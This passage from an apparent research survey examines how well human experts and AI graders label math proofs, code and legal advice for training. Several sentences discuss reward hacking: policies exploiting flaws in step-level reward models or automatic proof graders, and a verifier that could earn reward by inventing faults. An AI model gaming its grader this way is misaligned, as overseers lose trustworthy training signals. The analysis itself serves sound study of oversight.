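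Steps before the first mistake counted as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones counted as incorrect. If the first mistake in an eight-step solution was at step five, one decision produced four labels of each kind. Stopping at the first mistake saves time, and annotators don't have to decide whether a valid calculation from a false premise is right. But a later step may count as incorrect even if it doesn't depend on the mistake.

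Uesato and colleagues had two annotators label 20% of the solutions. They removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, as well as problems that annotators found ambiguous. This eliminated about a fifth of the data and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

The step labels improved the results only slightly. When a reward model trained on final answers chose the best of 96 solutions, 14.8% of the final answers were wrong, and 4.4% of the solutions with right answers contained a reasoning error. With a reward model trained further on step labels, these rates were 14.1% and 3.5%. Wrong reasoning probably rarely leads to the right whole number in grade-school arithmetic, so checking the final answer is a fair substitute for checking each step. The predictions of reward models trained only on final answers matched the step labels more closely than they matched the final-answer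 labels.

The annotators' disagreements were larger than these differences. Two annotators checked each model's solutions. For a model trained only to reach right answers, at least one annotator found a reasoning error in 31.7% of the solutions, but both did in only 7.9%. So they disagreed on almost a quarter of the solutions, even though the problems were grade-school level and they had reference solutions. For the model with the fewest reported reasoning errors (3.4%), the two annotators never flagged the same solution. They may have interpreted "major" mistake differently, or each may have missed errors that the other caught.

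OpenAI's PRM800K, which accompanied the 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, is the best-known later collection of step labels. Luong and colleagues credit that paper's approach with better results on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Human experts labelled each step, a method *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as high-quality but costly and hard to scale.

Developers have therefore looked for cheaper labels. One method has a model continue a solution many times from a given step, and counts the step as good if most continuations reach the known final answer. But as Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify*, this measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Step 6 of o3's solution would get a perfect score because it states the right answer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that reward models trained on imperfect step labels can have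 systematic flaws, and that a model trained against them may exploit those flaws without reasoning any better.

### Who grades proofs, and how long it takes

Many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check, so someone has to judge the argument itself. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges marked the proofs right or wrong. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, or had reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. Judges could decline proofs too far from what they knew, and they marked fewer than 3% of their verdicts as uncertain.

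The work took four weeks. Even if all 13 judges had worked full-time, they would have had only about 22 minutes per verdict on average. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges were given a list of possible faults from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, without its verdict. They said the list helped them find errors faster. To test for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the judges' before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

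Pandit and colleagues gave their graders much more time. They hired 52 people through Turing, a company that supplies expert annotators, and 35 of them had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The graders labelled every step of 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad problems. They could use the web, mathematical software and language models.

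Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the labels took another 63. The longest solution took up to four hours. In total, the 1,860 step labels took about 510 hours, or 16 minutes of expert time per label.

Under the strict grading instructions, a step was wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. If step 1 is "1 + 1 = 3" and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong. When a solution claimed that a second case followed "similarly", graders had to check that the earlier argument really applied. A step after the first mistake could still be correct if it didn't depend on that mistake. Uesato and colleagues' scheme didn't allow this, so the labels from the two projects aren't interchangeable. Graders marked 58% of the steps correct. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only four of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

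### How often experts agree

In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their errors were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. About 43% of the proofs in the corpus were correct, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.8. The earlier estimate for physicians in HealthBench was 0.36.

Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If all of them did, each judge accepted about 8% of the wrong proofs and rejected hardly any correct ones. The true rate of accepting wrong proofs could be higher, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error count as agreeing. Reading the same list of faults from o4-mini would make them more likely to overlook the same error.

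Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of proofs and tosses a coin when two proofs look equally good. Given one right and one wrong proof, she would choose the right one about 95% of the time. The equivalent estimates for GPQA questions were 77% for specialists and 56% for skilled non-experts. The gap between the proof judges and the GPQA specialists partly reflects the task, since the proof judges had a written argument to check and often an official solution to compare it with.

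Experts agree less often when they award points. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. *IMProofBench* (2025) similarly compares 144 pairs of grades for research-level problems.

| Proofs | Scale | Exact agreement | Within one point |
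|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems, written by models | Right or wrong | 90.4% | |
| Olympiad solutions with planted errors | 0–7 | 58% | 85% |
| Research-level problems, written by models | 0–3 | 56.2% | 89.6% |

Luong and colleagues say that olympiad graders usually give consistent scores, because most solutions earn either 5–7 points or 0–2. Ospanov and colleagues chose the target scores at random, which would have produced more solutions in the middle of the scale, where graders have to weigh one gap in the reasoning against another.

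In some other disagreements over research-level proofs, the model had cited a result that existed and applied, but the second grader didn't know it and marked the solution wrong. Such a grader may be working outside her own field, like the gastroenterologist judging heart and lung cases. Olympiad graders face this problem less often because the contests rely on a much smaller body of known results.

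These projects relied on people with mathematical training, so they can't show how much worse generalist raters would do on the same proofs. Ospanov and colleagues skipped the non-expert check in the procedure they were following because they considered proofs too specialised for it.

### Training a verifier on expert scores

A developer can't pay an expert to read every proof a model writes during training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek used a limited number of expert scores to train a model that graded the rest. They collected 17,503 proof problems, mostly from contests, and had an existing model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or critical gap.

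Shao and colleagues then trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the expert's score. Apart from a requirement about format, the reward was:

reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

When the expert had scored a proof 0, a verifier that predicted 0.5 earned half the reward, but one that predicted 0 because of an invented fault earned the full reward. The verifier's grading could therefore have the same problem as a solution that reaches the right answer by a wrong argument.

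The experts therefore also scored the verifier's lists of faults. Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a second model to check whether the alleged faults were real and justified the predicted score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating. The average rating of the lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model both helped set the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases.

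The verifier then served as the reward model for training a model to write proofs. As the proofs got better, the remaining errors became subtler and took people longer to find. At first, experts reviewed faults the verifier had suggested, which was easier than searching from scratch. Shao and colleagues later automated this work. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and other runs checked the alleged faults. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score, and if no analysis found a real fault, it received a 1.

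In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels matched experts' judgments well in quality checks.

The proofs that received a 1 are the riskiest, because if every run of the verifier misses the same fault, extra runs won't help and training will reward proofs that contain it.

Experts graded the finished system's competition proofs. With a great deal of computing, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. These results suggest that any remaining blind spots probably had little effect on problems of this kind.

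### Whether models grade as well as mathematicians

By 2025, models were roughly as good as expert judges at deciding only whether a proof was right or wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on 292 proofs from the corpus. GPT-5 matched the human labels 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when the majority verdict of five attempts was used, while pairs of human judges had agreed 90.4% of the time. With so few proofs, these figures could be off by about three points. A grader that rejected every proof would have matched the labels 64% of the time.

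Models were usually worse at judging their own proofs. o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of them correctly. A developer who uses the same model to write and grade proofs will therefore miss more errors than one who uses a different grader.

Step-level labels show that weaker graders tend to fail by accepting wrong steps. In Pandit and colleagues' test, GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and 21% of the wrong ones, while the older GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. One reward model built to score steps accepted 78% of the wrong ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that an equality held at a single point, then used it as if it held everywhere. The human graders caught this error, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, did not.

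Longer reasoning improved a grader's accuracy more than majority voting did. When the small open model gpt-oss-20B reasoned at length, its combined accuracy score rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Majority votes over as many as 16 quick attempts barely changed the score, apparently because the attempts missed many of the same errors.

Models have had more trouble assigning partial credit. Luong and colleagues released IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 solutions graded by human experts. Models had to sort the solutions into "correct", "almost", "partial" and "incorrect" without a reference solution. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

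Luong and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines, and had it grade proofs from 14 models. Its average grades for those models correlated with the human averages at 0.93 or higher. Averaging over 30 problems cancels many individual mistakes, so a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable at labelling single proofs, which is what training requires.

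The automatic grader accepted an invalid substitution in an attempted proof that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for positive numbers with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The proof used the standard fact that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt. It then replaced the sum in the assumption with this smaller quantity and concluded that eight times the fourth root of xyzt is at least xyzt. That doesn't follow. With x = 100 and the others equal to 1, the assumption holds (206 ≥ 100), but the conclusion would be that 25.3 ≥ 100. The human grader gave the proof 0 out of 7.

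The automatic grader was too harsh on an unusual geometry proof. It gave the proof 0 out of 7 because a key lemma was false as written. The lemma lacked one condition, which was easy to supply, and the human grader gave the proof 6. A mathematician can see whether a gap is easy to repair, but the reference solution is little help when a proof takes a different route.

The October 2026 results from Ospanov and colleagues suggest that awarding points remains difficult for models. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between grades more than small ones. The two experts reached 0.76. In the main comparison, models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Three of the four models the study examined most closely gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average, even after a majority vote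 of 16 attempts.

The test had only 48 solutions, so the gap between the best models and the experts could partly be chance. The errors were also planted, which Pandit and colleagues had avoided because planted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. Newer models may also do better.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) likewise treats expert grading as the gold standard, because an automatic grader can be less accurate on model-written proofs. It suggests examining cases where the two disagree, since these may show that a model is exploiting the automatic grader.

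### What a formal checker settles

Formal proof checking leaves much less to a grader's judgment. The author writes the statement and each step in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows by a permitted rule. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a small example, a proof that A implies (B implies A). In words, it goes like this:

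1. Assume A.
2. Assume B as well.
3. A holds, by line 1.
4. So B implies A, given the assumption in line 1.

Checking these lines doesn't require knowing what A and B stand for. If the checking program is sound, it won't miss a gap, even in a long proof. It would reject step 6 of o3's solution because the earlier steps don't rule out nonlinear functions.

Formal tools can also produce step labels for training. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification to build solutions with a deliberate error at a known step, so nobody has to find the first mistake. These labels are reliable, but the errors may again differ from natural ones.

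Someone still has to write the formal proof, and in 2025 this was much harder for models than writing an ordinary one. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the Putnam problems they tested. Those problems came from a larger benchmark, and Goedel-Prover-V2, the best formal model in their comparison, solved less than 19% of the full set. A private system, Seed-Prover, had already reached 50%.

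A failed attempt to formalise a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong. The translation may contain an error, or a step that any mathematician would accept may need pages of formal detail. A proof checker can therefore confirm a correct proof, but a human or model still has to grade any proof that nobody has formalised.

The checker also doesn't verify that the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone translating the problem about g(g(x)) adds the assumption that g is linear, o3's argument becomes a complete proof of the formal statement, and the checker accepts it. If the assumptions contradict each other by mistake, any conclusion follows, and the checker accepts that too. Notation can also change the meaning. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different.

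Comparing the formal statement with the original problem requires knowing both the mathematics and the formal language. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so checking it takes much less expert time than grading every step. The comparison is still easy to get wrong, and the corrections to FrontierMath show that experts make mistakes even in problems they wrote themselves.

If two formal proofs of the same correct statement both pass a proof checker, the check provides no basis for preferring either. One may explain why the result is true, while the other works through 40 cases. A developer who wants a model to write the first kind still needs preference labels, and students should provide some of them when the proof is meant for students.

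## Programming: what developers miss when they compare code

A formal proof checker covers every possible case, but someone must first translate the argument into a formal language. A program is already in a language that a computer can run, so a developer can test it directly. The test results give a reference answer for checking raters' comparisons, but only for the inputs tested.

### What running a program can settle

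Suppose two programs look up customers by surname, and both pass the same 50 tests. The first becomes very slow once there are a million customers. The second pastes whatever the user types into a database command, so an attacker could type an instruction to delete the records. If all 50 tests use ordinary names and a small database, neither fault will show up. Properties such as speed and security each need a separate reference to judge them against, and some properties have none.

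| Property | Available reference | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | Tests with known outputs | Inputs that nobody tested |
| Speed | A count of processor instructions on a demanding input | Other inputs and other hardware |
| Security | A static analyser, which searches code for dangerous patterns without running it | Weaknesses that fit no known pattern |
| Readability and design | Only developers' opinions | |

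Running code can also take a lot of preparation. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program may be incomplete or need particular hardware and exact software versions.

Running the code can make visual programs easy to compare. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a public voting site where users try both models' programs before choosing between them. In one example, two models wrote code for a photo gallery website. Both looked reasonable as code, but only one produced a working gallery. The site collected 4,731 votes from conversations in which the code had run.

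Zhuo and colleagues didn't have a second group vote after only reading the code, so their data can't show how much running it improves people's judgment. They found that most models predicted the votes better when given the results of running the code, such as screenshots. But the voters had seen the same results, so this is evidence that the models agreed with the voters more, not that they judged the code more accurately. For example, the results could look perfect even if a gallery's code had a serious security hole.

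### Three developers for each pair

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy directly by having 18 software developers compare pairs of programs, with three developers judging each pair. Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, nearly all had more than two years' experience, and 43% rated their own Python skills as advanced.

In each pair, one program was better according to an independent reference. There were 660 pairs for correctness, 352 for speed and 207 for security. For the security pairs, GPT-4o rewrote code that an analyser had flagged, and the researchers reran the analyser to confirm the fix.

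The majority verdicts scored 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for speed and 59.7% for security, so Liu and colleagues describe 15.1% to 40.3% of the tasks as unsolved. But they counted every undecided pair as half right. Readers can use the published ranges to separate the undecided pairs from the mistakes.

| Property | Chose the better program | Undecided | Chose the worse program | Accuracy when they chose |
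|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Speed | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The developers usually thought the two programs were equally secure, and rarely preferred the vulnerable one. They were much more willing to choose on speed, and chose the slower program in about a fifth of the pairs. If the form had required a choice and the developers had guessed on the undecided pairs, their security labels would have been right about 60% of the time.

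The developers' notes partly explain the differences. Developers could test correctness by hand, but they needed specialised knowledge to judge speed and security. Lack of time is a less likely explanation, because they spent longer on speed and security (about 9 minutes per developer) than on correctness (6.8 minutes).

Developers can also test speed by hand, but on a small input both programs may finish instantly. Without a demanding input, a developer has to know how the language works to tell which is faster. In one pair, one program counted characters with Python's built-in function, while the other used a hand-written loop. The built-in function is faster because it runs as optimised C code, but nothing in the program shows this. DeepSeek V2.5, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, chose the slower program.

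No security specialists took part, so the study can't show how much better they would have done. Some of the "equally secure" verdicts may also have been defensible, since static analysers sometimes flag harmless code.

The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A developer who doesn't know that a weakness exists has no reason to feel unsure, and these developers never reported low confidence. They scored lower on security than on speed, but were "very" confident more often about security (19.2% of verdicts) than about speed (11.3%).

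Even on correctness, all three developers sometimes made the same mistake. One task included counting the lower-case letters with odd character codes. Every model accounted for the "lower-case" requirement, which all three developers overlooked. The developers couldn't tell another pair of programs apart because they hadn't considered an input of zero.

### Developers and models make different mistakes

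The language models of 2024 did worse than the developers on correctness but better on speed and security.

| Judge | Correctness | Speed | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three developers | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 78.3% | 99.0% | 82.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 65.8% | 81.2% | 99.5% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 79.9% | 98.1% | 81.2% |

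The models' lead in the average comes entirely from security. Without it, the developers would average 79.9% and Llama 73.6%.

The models tended to focus on one detail and reason wrongly about the rest. One task was to extend a word into the shortest possible palindrome, so that "abb" becomes "abba". The right program looked for the longest palindrome at the end of the word. The wrong one started from the shortest, which would turn "abb" into "abbba". The developers chose the right program, while Claude and DeepSeek preferred the wrong one and justified this with false claims about the right one.

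The way Liu and colleagues built the pairs may have exaggerated these differences. In the correctness pairs, a person wrote the right program and a model wrote the wrong one. In the security pairs, GPT-4o wrote the safe version. A judge who preferred model-written code would therefore do badly on correctness and well on security. The researchers cite earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. Newer models may also have closed the gap on correctness.

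Model-written comments can also mislead a judge by making faulty code sound right, so Liu and colleagues removed comments by default. When they put the comments back, accuracy on correctness fell by 6.2% and 10.4% for two models they had trained as judges.

The three developers together spent 23.4 minutes on each pair. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10, about a hundred times the cost of asking Llama. This estimate is low because it assumes California's minimum wage, and experienced developers usually earn several times that.

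### Readable answers that don't solve the problem

Programmers also judge explanations, which they can't always check by running code. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. They used the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers by comparing them with accepted human answers and documentation. That rate is a poor guide to current models, but the answers made a good test of whether readers notice errors.

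Twelve people, mostly students with at least three years' programming experience, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They could run code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. Each person got through about five questions in 20 minutes, which left roughly four minutes to check and rate each pair of answers.

Participants failed to recognise incorrect ChatGPT answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Kabir and colleagues had chosen eight questions, and ChatGPT answered five of them incorrectly, so about 63% of participants' ChatGPT choices would have been wrong if they had ignored correctness completely. With only 56 comparisons, the gap between 63% and 77% could easily be chance, so the data don't show that wrong answers were more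 attractive than right ones.

Ten of the twelve participants named correctness as a reason for their preferences. But seven said they had believed wrong answers from ChatGPT because the answers were thorough, readable and logically explained, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between how familiar participants said they were with a topic and whether they missed errors, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't help.

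Recognizing ChatGPT's answers didn't prevent the mistakes either, since the participants correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time. The lay readers of medical answers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance at guessing the source.

Running the code would have caught only some of the errors. Among the incorrect answers to the 517 questions, 54% misunderstood the question or a concept in it, and 28% contained faulty code. For example, one person asked why a website's file upload area wasn't working. The cause was a missing identifier in the page's code, but ChatGPT suggested checking the file path and other irrelevant settings. A reader could follow all of that advice without seeing an error message, but the upload area still wouldn't work.

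### A model that reviews the code

A critique that points to a possible fault gives the rater something specific to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI to write such critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't always enforce this. The researchers then used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors rated highly.

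One program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's full path began with those characters, so it would also open files in similarly named folders, such as "/safedir-old". CriticGPT identified this flaw, but the same critique listed as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, which is at most a minor fault.

Other contractors, from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reviewed code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

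McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. They rank missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, as the second cause and the difficulty of the bugs as the third. General experience with a language may therefore not qualify someone to review every program written in it. The researchers also accept that some people could surely beat the models.

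The inserted bugs may have favoured CriticGPT, because it had trained on similar ones, so the researchers also used natural bugs that raters had found in ChatGPT's code. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's critique to another contractor's 63% of the time. They preferred critiques from contractors working with CriticGPT to those from unaided contractors 60% of the time.

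CriticGPT raised many more false alarms than the contractors did, including invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many serious problems as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than unaided contractors. They therefore helped mainly by deleting the model's bad comments, and less often by adding their own.

The researchers could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 critiques, adding a bonus to each one's reward model score for every passage it criticised, and choosing the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that missed fewer problems but raised more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which balance would give the best training labels.

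In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference is hard to interpret because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and some raters may have believed false alarms.

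In the experiment closest to preference labelling, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming puzzle, only one of which passed all the tests. They couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early model made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly. The puzzles were so hard that the researchers had to generate many attempts to get a passing solution, but the critic had only one attempt at each review and couldn't spot the remaining bugs.

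McAleese and colleagues assumed that finding more bugs would lead to better labels and a better model, but they didn't test this by training a model on the assisted labels. They also warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own.

### What reviewers do with the help

Later studies mostly looked at developers reviewing code at work or in realistic exercises, rather than raters choosing between two answers. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers with an average of 11 years' experience carry out 72 reviews of programs containing 48 planted problems. For some reviews, developers had no earlier comments to work from. For others, they started with ChatGPT's comments or with a perfect review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers told them was generated automatically.

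Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's comments and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found more minor problems than unaided reviewers but no additional serious ones. They also saved no time, even with the perfect review, because they still had to understand and check each comment. About 14 of the 48 problems were functional bugs and the rest involved issues such as documentation and duplicated code, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement in finding serious bugs.

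The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study behaved much like OpenAI's contractors, who often kept or deleted suggested comments but less often added their own. A rater who starts from a critique may catch the problems it mentions and stop looking for others. Having raters write their own review before seeing the critique might help, though it would take longer.

Models and people can also notice different faults. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4's comments with 739 comments by human reviewers on 240 proposed code changes. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes but identified only 10% of the problems people had raised. About 40% of its additional comments were meaningful.

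CriticGPT's lead over contractors came from a different task, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The contractors reviewed short, isolated programs, whereas human reviewers on a real project often know its history and conventions. Comparing a model's comments with existing human comments also gives the model no credit for bugs the reviewers missed, except in the separate count of additional comments.

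Developers may like model-assisted code reviews even when the reviews don't make them faster. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers generally preferred to start from a model's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises an industrial study of 4,335 proposed changes. Developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and changes took longer on average to complete.

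To reveal a fault, a check has to target it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which people supervised a coding agent whose program contained a silent defect, one that causes no obvious failure. In a task with faulty refund logic, rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Some people saw evidence of a defect and still didn't get it fixed.

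### Tests in place of raters

When a task has good tests, developers of language models can train on the test results instead of raters' judgments of correctness. Liu and colleagues list code execution alongside human and model judgments as a source of preference data.

They also made preference labels from programmers' revisions, since the new version of a piece of code is often better than the old one. They used a Llama model to filter out the unclear cases from 22,469 revisions, which left 20,641 preference pairs. They made another 41,595 pairs by having a stronger model correct a weaker model's code. A small model trained on both sets scored about 77% on average across the three properties, but only 58% on correctness. Revisions are therefore a poor substitute for tests of whether a program works.

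Tests help only if wrong programs fail them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on two simple tests per puzzle produced programs that passed easy checks and failed harder ones. Tests that come with real code changes can be even less informative. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied coding agents' changes that were meant to speed up software and had been accepted by project maintainers. Only 18 of 30 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the change had worked.

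Human approval doesn't guarantee security either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 73.5% of agents' proposals to reorganise code. Some of the accepted proposals introduced new warnings from a security analyser, without any visible discussion of security. The warnings may have been harmless.

Raters are still needed for readability and design, where even developers often have no shared preference. Liu and colleagues asked three developers which of two programs they would use for each of 309 tasks, and kept only the 145 pairs on which the developers' preferences did not conflict. The best model agreed with the developers on 71.7% of these pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that the developers' choice was sometimes one of several reasonable ones.

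Some companies therefore leave human review until last. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an automatic repair system in which a proposed fix must first make the failing test pass. A model then judges the fix's quality, and a wider set of automatic tests checks that nothing else has broken. The team responsible for the test reviews the fix only after these checks. Seeing which checks it passed lets reviewers concentrate on design and security, but may also make them less suspicious.

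## Law and other professional work: lawyers, clients and the absence of an answer key

Legal advice has no equivalent of a test suite. Most legal questions that people put to a chatbot never reach a court, and when one does, the ruling is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. As Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favours one side.

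### What a rater of legal advice has to check

At Scale AI, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, worked with professionals to list what a good legal answer needs. Much of their list comes down to four checks:

- Jurisdiction and authority: does the law apply where the client lives, and do the cited statutes and cases exist and support the point?
- Application: does the conclusion follow from the client's own facts?
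- Procedure: are the deadlines, forms and courts right?
- Omitted risk: does the answer leave out an exception, a missing fact or a danger that would change what the client should do?

Competent lawyers can make all these checks and still disagree. Statutes use vague words such as "reasonable", courts haven't resolved every question, and clients leave out facts. One lawyer may also advise a client to settle where another would fight, because they weigh the risk of losing differently.

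Raters can disagree about what a legal text means. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators judged whether simplified texts kept their legal meaning. They agreed only 26% of the time, and their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.10. The paper attributes the disagreement to legal interpretation, but an unclear rating scale could also cause it.

### Two answers to a tenant

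*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from the UK. A landlord is threatening to evict a tenant for keeping a dog. The contract has a "no pets" clause, but the landlord had promised that a dog would be fine. ChatGPT-4o and a property lawyer each wrote a one-paragraph answer.

| Check | ChatGPT-4o | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Treats the UK as one jurisdiction | Doesn't ask where in the UK the tenant lives |
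| Authority | Names two Acts but no sections | Cites a Supreme Court ruling and an Act, and explains why they matter |
| Application | Spoken consent may have changed the contract or waived the clause, if the tenant can prove it | Spoken consent probably fails if the contract requires changes in writing, and is arguable otherwise |
| Next step | Negotiate, then contact a housing charity | None |
| Omitted risk | How an eviction works | How an eviction works |

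The lawyer identified a clause that could decide the case, and the tenant can look for it in the contract. The lawyer also mentioned two legal avenues, but the published answer describes only one. The other may have been the rule that a landlord can't always go back on a promise a tenant has relied on.

Both answers omit that a landlord generally needs an order from a court or tribunal to evict a tenant. This is a serious gap, because someone who doesn't know this might move out or give up the dog after only a threat. Scotland also has its own tenancy law, and the answers date from 2024, so a rater today would have to check what has changed since.

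Two housing lawyers could disagree without either being mistaken, since one might prefer the lawyer's answer for its reasoning and the other might prefer the model's because it mentions evidence and tells the tenant where to get help.

### Whether laypeople would act on the advice

Schneiders and colleagues used 18 questions like this one, covering traffic, planning and property law. Three lawyers, one of whom co-wrote the paper, wrote the human answers. Participants living in the UK each read one answer per question, nine from the model and nine from the lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

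| Participants | Source shown | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, 50 people | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, another 50 people | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, 78 people | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Without labels, participants were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice. The gap was small on the nine-point scale but fairly consistent. If the differences between people were roughly normally distributed, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave the model a higher average rating. With labels, the difference was no longer significant, but the evidence that labelling itself changed preferences is weak because the test for this only just reached significance.

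In a third experiment, 110 people rated whether a model or a lawyer had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would correctly identify the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The model's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so length doesn't explain why participants preferred the model's. The model's answers were also harder to read by a standard formula, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. Another possible reason is that three of the model's 18 answers opened with words such as "As a lawyer", which the researchers removed only for the third experiment. The lawyers were also writing in an unfamiliar format, since they rarely advise a client in a single paragraph.

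None of these ratings measures correctness, since a person can be confident about acting on bad advice. Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was accurate.

In another of their questions, a homeowner was building a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. The model advised the homeowner to comply. It also cited section 106 of the planning Act, which mainly concerns agreements between developers and councils. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special rules apply, for example in a conservation area. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed the model's advice might have given up a fence that the law allowed.

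### Lawyers comparing legal work

Yang and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judge model-written work on 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as revising an indemnity clause and drafting questions for jurors.

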